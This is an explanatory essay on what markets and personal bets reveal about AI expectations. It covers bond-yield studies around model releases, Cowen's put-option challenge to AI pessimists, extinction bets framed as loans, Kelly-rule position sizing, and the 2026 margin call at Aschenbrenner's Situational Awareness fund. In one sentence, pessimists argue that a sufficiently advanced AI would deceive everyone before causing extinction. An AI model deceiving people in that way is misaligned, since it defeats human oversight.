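Most of the releases in these studies were closed models, which customers can use only through the company that made them. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it on their own computers. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, repeated the exercise with 47 releases between late 2022 and August 2025, adding open models from Meta, Alibaba, Mistral and others:

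| | Change in 30-year Treasury yield by 15 trading days after release |
|---|---|
| 24 closed releases | −18 basis points |
| 23 open releases | +13 basis points |
| Difference | 30 basis points |

When Björkegren pooled all the releases, the effect on yields was close to zero. The rise after open releases is the less certain part of the finding, because in several checks it was hard to distinguish from the general trend in yields. The difference between open and closed releases held up better. Model quality, lag behind the best model and, among open models, Chinese origin did not explain the pattern.

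This difference is hard to explain by AI's abilities alone. An open model that raises productivity should also raise tax revenue, so Kung and Paron's argument predicts that yields fall after both kinds of release. Open models can also replace workers, so job loss doesn't easily explain the difference either. The results fit better if investors care about who profits. A closed model may enrich a few wealthy owners who save most of the money, while an open one lets thousands of companies borrow to build their own products, which pushes rates up. Björkegren offers the borrowing explanation as one of many possibilities and has no direct evidence for it.

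Björkegren also found no meaningful difference in how yields moved around releases that made the Metaculus date earlier and those that made it later, which conflicts with the newer paper's main result. This is perhaps partly because his sample has so many open models, and the effects of open and closed releases could cancel within each group. When Andrews and Farboodi added Meta and DeepSeek to their sample, yields still fell around "faster" releases, but the evidence was weaker.

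### Could something else have moved yields?

Bond yields respond to so much other news that a few coincidences could distort the apparent effect of model releases. GPT-4 and Anthropic's first Claude model both came out on 14 March 2023, four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed and investors rushed into safe bonds. Ten-year yields rose by 51 basis points in the three months after a conflict began at the end of February 2026, according to PIMCO's *AI Financing Needs Do Not Override Cyclical Drivers of Yield* (2026). That is several times the typical movement around a model release.

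Andrews and Farboodi found that leaving out any single date made little difference to the result. Leaving out two or three never reversed the direction for "faster" releases, though some combinations made the result statistically insignificant. For long maturities, the result also held when they controlled for economic surprises, stock-market volatility and the tone of the news. The falls in yields around AI releases were still unusual when compared with changes around central bank meetings, inflation and jobs reports, technology conferences and government bond auctions. The direction was the same up to the end of 2023, in 2024 and in 2025, but the 2024 result rests on only three "faster" releases.

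It is unclear whether leaks explain why yields start to fall 10 to 15 trading days before a release. The evaluation group METR received GPT-4.5 a week early, and prices on the betting site Polymarket began to point to GPT-5 four days before it appeared. A few days' warning doesn't explain a fall that begins two or three weeks early, unless rumours were already moving the world's largest bond market. In the original study, the change in yields from five days before to five days after a release was not statistically significant. A wider window would capture the effects of more leaks, but also of more news unrelated to AI.

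Researchers also have to decide what counts as a release. In the 2025 version of their paper, Andrews and Farboodi dated OpenAI's o1 to its full release in December 2024. In the 2026 version, they dated it to the September 2024 preview. They also moved the date for Google's Gemini 2.0 from December 2024 to the end of January 2025, and the date for xAI's Grok 1.5 by almost seven weeks. Each choice is defensible, and the main result held with all the changes combined. But after a shift of seven weeks, the yield changes in the two versions cover largely different weeks for the same model.

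The consistency of the falls is suspicious. If release dates bring important news, yields should move more than usual around them, up after some releases and down after others. The first version of the paper instead found movements of ordinary size, mostly downward, which its authors wrote they had not expected. Investors who learn from experience shouldn't be surprised in the same direction for three years, and yields should have risen around the 13 releases that disappointed forecasters on Metaculus.

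Andrews and Farboodi suggest that those 13 releases were not really bad news. They looked at a second Metaculus question, on whether AI will match human intelligence before 2040, where the probability rose by an average of 1.3 percentage points around "faster" releases and 0.5 points around "slower" ones. But nearly all of that movement came in 2022 and 2023, because the forecast had passed 95% by autumn 2023 and had little room left to rise.

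### From a change in yields to a timeline

Adding up the falls in yields gives implausible totals. Björkegren calculates that the 2023 and 2024 releases would together have lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when the average yield was about 4.25%. PIMCO found that a long-term real rate fell by a total of about one point on 43 release days since January 2023. The same rate rose by about one point over the whole period, so it must have risen by about two points on the other days. MSCI's *The Limits of AI Debt as a Driver of Treasury Yields* (2026) reports that by September 2026 long-term yields were at their highest for several years. AI may have contributed to that rise too, through borrowing for data centers and news that arrived between releases. Release windows capture only part of what investors learn about AI, and that part may be unrepresentative.

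Even a perfectly measured change in yields would not be enough to work out what investors believed beforehand. If bonds become worthless to their holders once transformative AI arrives, the formula used earlier for long-term rates implies that a fall of ten basis points in the 10-year yield could mean investors lowered their probability of AI within ten years from 50% to 49.5%, or from 2% to 1%. If workers' fears or the government's finances explain the fall instead, investors may have concluded that AI will arrive sooner.

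The studies are moderate evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, which makes it harder to dismiss low real yields by saying that bond traders have never thought about it. But the studies also weaken the argument that low yields imply long AI timelines, because yields seem to fall when AI progress speeds up. Anyone who correctly guessed that a closed model would beat expectations, and shorted long-term bonds two or three weeks before its release, would on average have lost money.

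## Bets on human extinction and the question of shorting the market

Bond yields are a poor guide to fears of extinction, because hopes of rapid growth should push yields in the same direction. Tyler Cowen has suggested looking at what the pessimists own. If they really expect AI to kill everyone, he argues, they should be short the market. Hardly any of them are, which he takes as a reason to doubt that they believe it.

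### Cowen's challenge

Cowen put the argument to effective altruists and other pessimists in Marginal Revolution's *Effective Altruists and finance theory* (2024). He returned to it in Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), where he suggests spending $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options and keeping the rest of one's money in ordinary investments. A put option is the right to sell an asset at a fixed price until a set date. It gains value when the asset's price falls, and the buyer can't lose more than the option's price. Cowen considers such spending insurance, given what pessimists believe.

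Suppose a share index stands at 100, and a one-year option to sell it at 70 costs $0.50 (the prices are invented). A pessimist buys $5,000 of these options. If AI causes a panic and the index falls to 40, each option pays $30, and the pessimist receives $300,000. If there is no crash, the pessimist loses the $5,000 and buys new options the next year, at 70% of the index's new level. The pessimist therefore doesn't need to know the year of the crash, and a long boom beforehand doesn't ruin the trade.

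Cowen thinks most of the bad scenarios include a period of alarm before the end. Prices would fall when people recognised that doom might be coming, and the pessimist could sell the options then. Several pessimists told him at a conference in Berkeley that the end would come as a complete surprise, because a sufficiently advanced AI would deceive everyone. Cowen replies in Marginal Revolution's *A funny feature of the AI doomster argument* (2024) that they are predicting no more investors will ever be persuaded, either by events or by arguments. He asks why the pessimists are already convinced if another twenty years of evidence won't convince anyone else.

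Cowen gives pessimists little credit for having bought Nvidia, since someone who owns shares can be wrong about AI and still earn a normal return. Most put options of this kind expire worthless, so people have little reason to buy them unless they fear a crash. This is why he says people's shorts "reveal your true soul". He suspects that many pessimists don't, deep down, expect things to be so bad.

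### Why a pessimist might own shares instead

The most common reply is that dangerous AI would be good for share prices until very late. The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, mostly expects AI to boost the economy enormously, with some risk that it kills everyone. Shorting the market would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Matthew Yglesias writes in the newsletter Slow Boring that people worried about AI safety have given him mostly bullish investment advice. They told him to buy Nvidia, and some recommended call options on index funds. AI has to become very capable before it can kill everyone, and very capable AI should make a lot of money.

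This explains why pessimists own shares, but someone who agrees with Chivers could keep their shares and still follow Cowen's plan by spending 1% of their savings each year on put options.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the view that AI will probably kill everyone, raised a more fundamental objection in response to Chow, Halperin and Mazlish's argument about interest rates. Prices move ahead of events, he argues, because a few far-sighted traders expect to be paid once everyone else agrees about what happened. That moment comes after a pandemic or a bankruptcy, but it can't come after extinction. A professional trader who bets on doom would die if right and lose their job if wrong, so even traders who see it coming have little reason to make the trades that would move prices. On this view, market prices are evidence only that investors won't soon come to believe in doom, which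 could be true whether or not doom is coming.

Yudkowsky contrasts AI with an asteroid. Astronomers could calculate an asteroid's path, and the public would probably believe them months in advance. He thinks it is naive to expect such agreement about AI two years before it kills everyone. Alarming news might convince a tenth of traders that something is wrong, but those traders would still have to guess whether others would act on the news.

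The newsletter Strange Loop Canon at first sided with Cowen but came to agree with Yudkowsky and Zvi Mowshowitz that no good bet is available, at least to people who expect a sudden end and can't foresee the path to it. It also criticizes this belief as unfalsifiable, since the day before the end would look like any other day.

In Marginal Revolution's *Adding to the barrel of finance fallacies* (2026), Cowen calls the position absurd, though not strictly self-contradictory. He finds it odd to claim an oracle's foresight for oneself and hardly any for other people. But a person can have general reasons to expect a disaster without expecting a warning. A geologist may be confident that a fault will rupture and that no tremor will come first. Cowen's objection is stronger against pessimists who cite each new AI incident as evidence for their view, because other people can see those incidents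 too.

### When fear comes first

The two sides mostly disagree about which futures are likely:

| Future | Put options | AI shares | Money borrowed and spent earlier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares rise until sudden extinction | Expire worthless | Gain, but only help if the owner sells in time | Nobody repays it |
| Panic, then extinction | Pay if the panic lasts long enough to sell | Rise, then fall | Nobody repays it |
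| Panic, then governments stop AI and people survive | Pay | Probably fall | The borrower repays it |
| AI goes well | Expire worthless | Probably gain | The borrower repays it, perhaps easily |

The third future is the best case for Cowen's options because the buyer would be alive to collect, money would still be useful, and AI shares would probably do badly. Some forum users have proposed a similar bet on a data center moratorium. If it passes, the pessimist collects in a future where they expect to live longer.

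In other cases, fear has moved prices before the feared event happened. Yudkowsky himself mentions that Wei Dai, a fellow forum user, reported huge profits from guessing that people would soon notice Covid and that put options would become more expensive. In February 2026, a blog post by Citrini Research briefly shook Wall Street, according to The Irish Times' *Wall Street’s latest AI jitters reveal a nervous market* (2026). The post described a scenario in which, by 2028, AI had pushed unemployment above 10% and caused a financial crisis. Software shares, which had already fallen a lot, fell further. Cowen dismissed the post as bad macroeconomics, but the episode supports his claim that investors can be frightened by a scenario. However, this scenario was an economic crisis rather than extinction, and someone holding options would have had to sell quickly to profit.

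Whether the options are worth buying depends on how often a crash comes first. At $0.50 for a payoff of $30, the option in the example breaks even if such a crash has a 1-in-60 chance each year, or 1.7%. Suppose ordinary panics account for 1%, so AI has to add another 0.7 percentage points. Someone who thinks extinction is 50% likely within ten years, spread evenly, has 5 points a year to draw on. For them, the options make money on average if more than about 13% of the fatal futures include a crash first. Someone who puts extinction at 10% would need a crash first in about two-thirds of those futures. (Crashes in futures that people survive would count too. On the other hand, a payoff is worth less if there are only a few weeks left to spend it.)

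Cowen's challenge is therefore most awkward for people who think extinction is very likely and expect at least some warning. Holding a bet while waiting for a panic can also be expensive. One fund that holds futures on market volatility, which gain in a panic, lost about 90% of its value in roughly five years. Cowen answers that if extinction comes suddenly, a buyer who paid for the options out of savings has not given up any spending.

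Not owning put options is weak evidence that any one pessimist is insincere, because hardly anyone buys them, whatever they fear. Suppose 10% of sincere pessimists would own some, compared with 2% of those who only half believe what they say. An observer who thinks a pessimist is 80% likely to be sincere should lower that figure only to about 79% on learning that the person owns none. The evidence is stronger for a group. If none of 50 pessimists owned any, either few were sincere or sincere pessimists buy such options much less than 10% of the time. The latter is quite plausible, since many of them expect AI shares to boom or expect catastrophe to come without warning. People who feared nuclear war during the Cold War didn't generally rearrange their savings either, and few would call their fears insincere.

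### Paying the pessimist in advance

A pessimist who bets on human extinction could not collect after winning, so the optimist pays first. The pessimist can spend the money while the world lasts and repays a larger sum if it survives.

Bryan Caplan and Yudkowsky made the first well-known bet of this kind in January 2017. Caplan (2017) paid Yudkowsky $100, and Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for US inflation, if non-aligned AI has not ended the world before 1 January 2030. The world counts as not having ended if biological humans are still "running around on the surface of the Earth". Caplan also wins if someone deliberately ends the world with an AI under their control. The debt passes to Yudkowsky's heir, provided the heir has inherited more than $200 from him.

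Yudkowsky asked to bet on the end of the world partly because Caplan had never lost a public bet, and he half-jokingly hoped that Caplan's winning streak would save the world. The terms required Caplan to mention this in the announcement. Yudkowsky himself had lost two bets of several thousand dollars each in 2016, one against the Go program AlphaGo and the other against Donald Trump's election. He commented under Caplan's post that the bet did not necessarily represent "a strong epistemic stance on my part".

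Vasco Grilo and Greg Colbourn made a much larger bet in 2024. Colbourn thought AGI was at most five years away and had about a 90% chance of causing doom. Grilo put the yearly risk of human extinction at one in ten million. Grilo transferred €10,000 to PauseAI, a campaign group that Colbourn supports. If Colbourn or any of his heirs are alive at the end of 2027, they must pay Grilo, or an organisation of his choice, €20,000 in January 2028, adjusted for US inflation since April 2024. Colbourn's side would owe nothing after any catastrophe that left none of them alive, whether or not AI caused it.

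Colbourn then took a second bet, which Caplan (2026) announced in *Another End-of-the-World Bet*. Colbourn received $250 and will owe $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 1 January 2030. Caplan notes that this time he would double his money in less than four years, but that anyone who fears AI should think he is more likely to lose than in 2017.

In December 2026 all three bets were still running:

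| | Paid in advance | Owed if the world survives, before inflation | Deadline | Real interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caplan and Yudkowsky | $100 | $200 | 1 January 2030 | 5.5% a year |
| Grilo and Colbourn | €10,000 | €20,000 | End of 2027 | About 21% a year |
| Caplan and Colbourn | $250 | $500 | 1 January 2030 | At least 19% a year |

One reader of Caplan's 2017 post described a bet with the conditions reversed. The reader paid Yudkowsky $10 in 2008 and will receive $1,000, adjusted for inflation, if someone creates a non-aligned superintelligence and the world is not destroyed. Ignoring interest, Yudkowsky expects to gain if he thinks the chance of both happening is below 1%. He could believe that because he thinks such an AI would almost certainly kill everyone, or because he thinks nobody will build one.

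### The bet as a loan

The last column of the table lists interest rates because these bets are loans. The economist Scott Sumner commented under Caplan's post that, apart from the publicity, the bet was just a loan, and compared it to a mortgage. Caplan described the deal as mainly a bet that real interest rates would stay below 5.5%, since at that rate he could double his $100 by 2030 without the bet.

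To see what a pessimist reveals by taking the money, let r be the highest real rate they would pay for a loan if they thought there was no risk of extinction. They would then be willing to repay up to (1 + r)^T dollars after T years for each dollar they receive now. The bet requires them to repay $2, but only if the world survives. If p is their probability of extinction, they gain from the bet when

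2 × (1 − p) < (1 + r)^T

p > 1 − (1 + r)^T ÷ 2

For Yudkowsky's bet, T is 13. If he would normally pay no more than 2%, then 1.02^13 is about 1.29, and accepting the bet implies a probability above 35%. If he would normally pay 5%, 1.05^13 is about 1.89, and the bet implies only about 6%:

| Highest real rate the borrower would normally pay | Lowest probability implied by Yudkowsky's bet (13 years) | Lowest probability implied by Colbourn's bet with Grilo (3.7 years) |
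|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35% | 46% |
| 5% | 6% | 40% |
| 10% | None | 29% |

A bet on extinction is evidence of the pessimist's beliefs only to the extent that they agree to pay more interest than they normally would. If Yudkowsky's normal rate is 2%, his bet costs him an extra 3.5 percentage points a year, which he should accept only if he thinks the yearly risk of extinction is about that high. If his normal rate is 5%, he pays only half a point extra. An outsider who knows the bet's terms but not his normal rate can't tell which case applies. Colbourn's bets are more informative because repaying double in under four years is expensive for almost any borrower.

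But a bank won't be repaid after extinction either. If a pessimist can still borrow from a bank at 2%, the loan is better than a bet at 5.5%, however likely they think extinction is. Spending savings that earn 2% is also cheaper than the bet. So these bets make financial sense only for someone who has no cheaper source of money. Yudkowsky has made the related point that a pessimist who has to lock away the repayment as security gains nothing, because they could have spent that money instead.

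Critics told Colbourn that he could have borrowed €10,000 and donated it. He replied that banks wouldn't lend to him because he had no stable income, despite his considerable assets, and that loans secured on his cryptocurrency cost about 10% and might become more expensive. He also bet because he thought a donation to PauseAI in 2024 would do more than twice as much good as one at the end of 2027, and because he expected his investments to more than double if the world survived. He wanted to show publicly how serious he was, which he thought would work best with a large sum, and had offered to bet up to $250,000.

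Colbourn put the chance that he would never have to repay at about 50%. On that estimate, his expected repayment was half of €20,000, which equalled the €10,000 he would receive, so he would break even before interest. He would have preferred a five-year bet, but said he had made an exception on the deadline to get the first bet of this kind agreed. He had so many other reasons to accept that he might have taken the same bet at a probability of 20%, so we can learn far more about his beliefs from his statements than from the terms.

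The bet reveals even less about the optimist's beliefs. Grilo compared it with shares that return 5% a year after inflation, and calculated that he needed to receive 60% of the promised repayment on average. By accepting, he showed only that he thought the combined chance of extinction and non-payment was below about 40%. He put the chance of extinction at one in ten million, but someone with a fairly strong fear of AI could have accepted the same terms.

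### Spending, pensions and mortgages

If these bets are just expensive loans, pessimists should perhaps take out ordinary loans instead. Caplan says he has never met a pessimist who claimed to be borrowing massively to enjoy their final years, and he thinks they obviously would if they took their view seriously.

Large loans for that purpose are hard to get, because banks lend against a salary or a house. A borrower who spends the money on holidays also has to make monthly payments in the years before extinction. Someone who believes there is a 50% chance of extinction within ten years must also plan for a 50% chance of living on with the debt. A large mortgage isn't clear evidence of pessimism, because the borrower may only have wanted a bigger house.

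Daniel Kokotajlo gave his AI timelines as the reason his family hadn't paid off its student loans and he had financed a car for as long as possible instead of buying it outright. These choices fit his forecast, but they cost little if he is wrong, and many people with no opinion about AI make them too.

A pessimist's pension contributions are also weak evidence that they don't believe what they say. Suppose a worker thinks there is a 30% chance of extinction before retirement, and their employer adds $500 to every $1,000 they save. Even without any investment growth, each $1,000 is worth 0.7 × $1,500 = $1,050 on average, so the worker has good reason to keep saving. They may also save a little extra in case they are wrong about extinction and AI takes their job instead.

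It is also hard to tell what people believe about AI from their decision to stop saving. One reader of Strange Loop Canon had met people who were proud of not saving for retirement because of AGI, but called finding thin excuses not to save "a time-honored activity". The reader also pointed out that expecting either sudden death or unimaginable wealth would justify spending now, so someone who stops saving may be optimistic about AI. A change in behavior would be better evidence than a habit of not saving, for example if a careful saver stopped contributing soon after revising a forecast and had no other obvious reason.

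Many of the people most worried about AI wouldn't spend the extra money on themselves. They want to prevent the disaster, and they may keep their savings so that they can work on preventing it for years without a salary. They can therefore spend little and still assign a high probability to human extinction.

In an older forum post, Kokotajlo tried to find a bet that would suit such a person. He gave about a 50% chance that by 2030 it would be too late to influence how AI turned out. Money would be nearly worthless to him after that point, and he didn't need much more before then. He wanted knowledge and help from capable people who shared his goals but expected AI to take longer, so he suggested that they spend the next five years acting as if his timelines were correct, after which he would act as if theirs were.

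This has the same structure as Caplan's bets, with work in place of money. Kokotajlo receives help when he thinks it matters most, and returns it only if there is still something to work on. If he thinks there is a 50% chance he will never have to return it, he should be willing to promise up to two years of later help for each year he receives now. Someone with longer timelines might accept because they think the later years will matter more. But they would have to trust him to spend five years on plans he had once thought mistaken, and neither could easily check how hard the other was trying.

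## Position size, borrowing and the Situational Awareness fund

Caplan and Yudkowsky could both afford to lose their bet. People who put most of their savings behind a view of AI also have to decide how much to stake, and they can't work that out from a timeline. Even if they are right about the odds, they can go broke by betting too much.

### The Kelly rule

Suppose a person can bet at even odds, over and over, on events that really are 60% likely. Betting everything each time gives the highest average winnings, but the first loss takes all the money. In 1956 John Kelly, a researcher at Bell Labs, worked out what fraction to stake so that the money grows fastest in the long run. If a winning bet pays b dollars per dollar staked and the probability of winning is p, the fraction is

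f = p − (1 − p) ÷ b

At even odds b is 1, so this person should stake 0.6 − 0.4 = 20% of their money each time. A win multiplies the money by 1 + bf and a loss multiplies it by 1 − f. The Kelly fraction gives the highest growth when wins come up as often as their probability suggests:

| Share of money staked each time | What $100 becomes after 60 wins and 40 losses | Average over all possible results |
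|---|---|---|
| 10% | $450 | $724 |
| 20% | $749 | $5,050 |
| 40% | $78 | $220,000 |
| 60% | 2 cents | $8.4 million |

Someone who stakes 40% will typically lose money on a series of favorable bets. The average is high only because a few very lucky bettors win fortunes. The Kelly rule suits people who care about percentage changes in their wealth, while someone who values every dollar equally would use the last column and stake everything.

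For a contract that costs c dollars and pays $1, the rule becomes f = (p − c) ÷ (1 − c). A forecaster who thinks an event is 60% likely should stake a third of their money if the contract costs 40 cents. Long shots justify much smaller stakes. The index option described earlier cost $3 and paid $60 if the market doubled, so a buyer who thought a doubling was 10% likely should stake only 0.1 − 0.9/19, or about 5%. Habryka's plan to put 2–5% of a portfolio into call options is close to that.

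The rule assumes that the forecaster's probability is right. If the forecaster thinks the market's 40% is as likely to be right as their own 60%, they should use 50%, and the stake falls from a third to a sixth. A forecaster whose 60% already allows for such doubts doesn't need to reduce the stake on a single bet further. But people bet where they disagree most with the market, which is also where they are most likely to be mistaken.

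Betting too little is also safer than betting too much. In the table, a person who stakes half the Kelly fraction still gets about three quarters of the growth rate from the full Kelly stake, while one who stakes double the fraction has a slightly negative growth rate. Someone who puts 20% of their money into each of five companies that all depend on the AI boom continuing has staked all of it on the boom.

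### Shares and borrowed money

For a share, the Kelly fraction is approximately

f = μ ÷ σ²

where μ is the return the investor expects above the safe interest rate and σ is the volatility, the standard deviation of yearly returns. An AI share with an expected excess return of 20% and a volatility of 60% gives 0.20 ÷ 0.36, or 0.56. Even an investor who is confident that the share will beat cash by 20% a year should therefore keep almost half their money out of it.

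Long-run growth above the safe rate is about fμ − ½f²σ². The first term grows in proportion to the position size f, but the second grows with the square of f. For example, an investor without borrowing who gains 10% and then loses 10% ends up down 1%. At 4x leverage, the same moves become a 40% gain and a 40% loss, and the investor ends up down 16%.

| Position ÷ investor's own money | Typical value of $100 after a year, relative to cash | Fall that wipes out an investor who doesn't sell |
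|---|---|---|
| 0.56 | $106 | None |
| 1 | $102 | 100% |
| 2 | $73 | 50% |
| 4 | $12 | 25% |

The middle column applies to an investor who constantly trades to keep the same leverage. An investor who starts at a leverage of 4 and doesn't trade loses everything if the share falls 25%. A share this volatile has roughly a 60% chance of falling that far below its starting price at some point in the year.

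By the Kelly rule, leverage of 4 makes sense at this volatility only if the investor expects the share to beat cash by 144% a year. If short sales and put options reduced the portfolio's volatility to 25%, the investor would only need to expect it to beat cash by 25% a year. The case for heavy borrowing therefore tends to depend on whether the hedges work.

### How a margin call spreads

Lenders act before a borrower has nothing left. Suppose an investor has $100, borrows $200 and buys $300 of shares, and the bank requires the investor's own money to be at least 25% of the position. A fall of about 11% in the share price would break that limit.

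If the shares fall 15%, the position is worth $255 and the investor's own part is $55, or 22% of it. An investor with no other cash has to sell $35 of shares to get back to 25%. If the sale is large enough to push the price down another 5%, the investor falls below the limit again and has to sell $33 more. After a second 5% drop and a third sale, the investor has $35 left, although the shares are down only 23%.

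If the shares then return to their original price, an investor with no debt would have the full $100 again, but this investor has only $78 because they sold so many shares near the lowest price.

### From an essay to a portfolio

The largest test so far is Situational Awareness, the hedge fund of former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner. A hedge fund pools money from rich people and institutions under light restrictions, and can borrow and sell short. In June 2024, two months after OpenAI fired him, Aschenbrenner published a 165-page essay, also called *Situational Awareness*. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible", according to The New Atlantis' *Gaining Situational Awareness About the Coming Artificial General Intelligence*, and expected superintelligence soon after. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Leopold Aschenbrenner*, he said AI was an industrial process that would need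 giant computing clusters, power plants and chip factories.

Many of Aschenbrenner's predictions have come true, and *On Leopold Aschenbrenner* (Varun, 2026) quotes a list of them from the *New Yorker*. Dubach scored his essay in May 2026 in *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, counting eight technology and infrastructure predictions as right and eight predictions about politics and the economy as wrong. *A 25-year-old AI investor lost $30 billion betting on AI* (Lutz, 2026) also points out that the broader economy has not followed his forecasts.

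| Prediction | By late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI outperforms people with PhDs at intellectual tasks | Right |
| Spending on AI infrastructure rivals the US defense budget by 2027 | Right, and early |
| Electric power limits the US build-out more than chips do | Right |
| Traditional software companies struggle | Right |
| The US government treats AI as a security matter and tightens controls | Mostly wrong: it loosened export controls |
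| Economic growth above 10% a year | Not yet: about 3% in 2026 |
| AGI by 2027 | Not yet due |

Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness fund launched in 2024 with about $225 million from backers including Patrick and John Collison, the founders of the payments company Stripe, and the trading firm Jane Street. *How a 23-year-old former OpenAI researcher turned a viral AI prophecy* (Goldman, 2025) reports that Aschenbrenner had almost all of his net worth in the fund. He chose listed shares over start-ups because he thought only the most liquid markets were big enough for a bet on AGI.

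If AI companies keep building data centers, the inputs in shortest supply should become more expensive. The fund therefore bought companies that supply memory chips, electricity and computing capacity. It also bought bitcoin miners, some of which were turning their sites into data centers (Goldman, 2026, *Why Leopold Aschenbrenner’s AI hedge fund is betting big on power companies*). At the end of March 2026, five companies made up more than three quarters of the US shares it disclosed: Bloom Energy (power generation), SanDisk (memory), CoreWeave (rented AI chips), and the former miners IREN and Core Scientific. The fund also bet against software companies such as Adobe and Salesforce, whose products AI might replace.

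The fund also held put options on chip companies, including Nvidia. *Inside Leopold Aschenbrenner's Q1 2026 13F* (2026) values them at $8.46 billion out of $13.68 billion of disclosed positions. These figures count options at the value of the shares they cover, which is usually far more than the options cost. The fund probably held the puts to protect itself if AI shares fell together, although someone who saw only the puts could have thought Aschenbrenner was pessimistic about AI.

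The Situational Awareness fund gained 47% after fees in the first half of 2025, and Varun gives gains of 33% and 56% for the next two quarters. It gained 439% in the first half of 2026. A $100 investment at the start of 2025 would have grown to about $1,640 by the end of June 2026. The *Wall Street Journal* had reported a 270% gain for January to May 2026, so the fund must have risen about 46% in June.

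### July 2026

AI shares fell sharply in July as investors worried about how companies would pay for data centers and about Chinese competition. On 28 July the memory maker SK Hynix fell 14.7% in Seoul, according to The Energy Mag's *Aschenbrenner’s $24B AI Hedge Fund Unwinds Trades After Losses*. The fund's main holdings fell between 27% and 54% over the month. The software shares it had sold short rose, so it lost money on those too.

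The puts on chip companies helped little. SpotGamma's *Anatomy of a Margin Call* (2026) estimates that the smaller infrastructure companies fell two to four times as much as the large chip makers that the puts covered. Such a hedge can fail when the fund needs it, even if it works in ordinary months, when the two groups move by similar amounts.

Borrowing turned the loss into an emergency. Roytburg (2026), in *The power couple of AI is getting married in Carmel*, cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the fund was leveraged three to four times, and explains this as borrowing three to four dollars for each dollar of capital. That would be a leverage of four to five as defined here. CNBC reported "as much as four times". Neither figure can apply to the whole fund throughout July, because an investor with a leverage of 4 would lose 120% of their capital if their shares fell 30%. About a third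 of the fund's assets were private holdings, and it was selling shares during the month.

NDTV's *He Was Called The "Nostradamus" Of AI, Then His Fund Lost Billions* reports that some banks had offered to lend the fund four to five times its capital, although Barclays turned it away because so much of its money was in one sector. When prices fell, the lenders demanded more collateral. The fund sold shares to raise it, which pushed prices down further. Rival traders worked out what the fund owned and sold those shares short, expecting that it would have to sell more. Aschenbrenner compared this to a bank run in a letter that Sen and Saini (2026) saw.

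He had not expected it. The Next Web's *The man who wrote the AI-boom bible just got margin-called* describes a letter of 24 July in which he called the sell-off one of the best times to buy since early 2025 and, in a postscript, invited clients to add money on 1 August. Just before the market opened on 30 July, the fund sold most of its listed shares to the hedge fund Citadel at more than 10% below the market price. CTech, citing Reuters, puts the portfolio at about $16 billion, so the discount alone may have cost the fund more than $1.6 billion. The fund repaid its lenders and kept its private holdings, including a stake in Anthropic worth roughly $5 billion.

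Outsiders know the fund's percentage loss better than its dollar loss. Aschenbrenner told investors that the fund had lost about 67% in July. Bloomberg and CNBC put its assets at $45 billion at the start of the month, which implies a loss of about $30 billion and matches Lutz's estimate. Others report a loss of $35 billion, the difference between $45 billion and the roughly $10 billion left. But a 67% loss would have left about $15 billion, so the reports must be counting assets in different ways. The *Financial Times* says only that the fund managed more than $20 billion before the crisis.

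### Down 65% and up 88.5%

The fund lost 65% after fees in the third quarter, yet it was still up 88.5% for the year to the end of September, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel*. Both figures are correct. A gain of 439% turns $1 into $5.39, and a loss of 65% leaves 35% of that, so 5.39 × 0.35 = 1.89. (The fund was up about 80% for the year after July, so it must have gained roughly 5% in August and September.)

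These returns describe a dollar that was in the fund from the first day of the year. Most of the money may have done much worse, because the fund was largest just before it fell. Suppose it had two investors:

| | Invested | Value on 30 June | Value on 30 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early investor, from 1 January | $100 | $539 | $189 |
| Late investor, from 1 July | $400 | – | $140 |
| Both together | $500 | – | $329 |

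The fund can truthfully report a gain of 88.5%, although its investors as a group have lost about a third of what they put in. Even the early investor has lost $350 since June.

Jane Street may be a real example. Doherty, Natarajan and Benitez (2026) report in *Jane Street lost $15 billion in its first down month in a decade* that Jane Street's stake in the fund was flat for the year, although the fund was up about 80%. The most likely reason is that Jane Street added money during the year. An investor with $100 in the fund on 1 January who added another $116 on 1 July would have been almost exactly even after the July loss.

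Returns are also easy to confuse with changes in disclosed holdings. Large US investment managers must list certain holdings after each quarter in a filing known as a 13F. *Leopold Aschenbrenner's AI Fund Cut Its Reported Holdings 92% in One Quarter* (Beren, 2026) describes the change between the fund's June and September lists. The September list was worth $1.58 billion, according to *爆仓的“AI股神”写了一封167页的长信* (晓静, 2026). The 92% is a drop in reported holdings, not a loss, and most of it reflects the sale to Citadel. The list would have shrunk in much the same way if the fund had sold the shares at a profit. CTech makes a different mistake by applying the 67% loss to the $16 billion share portfolio, since the letter gave the 67% for the fund as a whole.

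The filings list US-listed shares and exchange-traded options on them. They leave out short sales, loans, private stakes, most foreign shares and swaps, which are contracts with a bank that pay the fund the return on a share it does not own. The March list therefore omitted the fund's investments in SK Hynix and Anthropic and its short positions in software, and it did not show how much of the portfolio the fund had bought with borrowed money. The fund did not file the list until the middle of May, and by July it had built up a large position in Nebius, another computing company.

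A follower who copied the list would therefore have bought part of a different portfolio. With no borrowing, they would also have survived July.

### The rebound and the October sell-off

Prices recovered within hours of the sale. By 3 p.m. on 30 July, the shares Citadel had taken over were up 20–27%, SpotGamma reports. With a forced seller gone, other investors had one less reason to expect further falls. But Cipher Mining, which the fund had never owned, rose 28%, and Bloom Energy had just announced record results, so the sale doesn't explain the whole recovery. A 20% rise on $16 billion of shares is $3.2 billion, close to a third of what the fund had left.

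The fund began trading listed shares again in September, without borrowing. At the end of that month it held $440 million of SharonAI, an Australian computing company, and smaller positions in several companies it had favored before. AI shares then fell again. In October SharonAI lost 58%, IREN 41% and Nebius 35%, according to Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness rebuilt AI exposure ahead of October selloff*. The filing doesn't show whether the fund still owned these shares in October, and the 88.5% gain only covers the period through September. If the fund kept all its SharonAI shares through October, it lost about $255 million on them, or 2.5% of a $10 billion fund. Because it hadn't borrowed to buy them, no bank could have demanded more collateral.

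In August, *SEC subpoenas Wall Street banks over Situational Awareness* (Parmar, Doherty and White, 2026) reported that the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, had demanded information from major banks about the fund's trading. Such an inquiry doesn't mean that the fund is the target or that anyone broke the law. The fund said it would cooperate.

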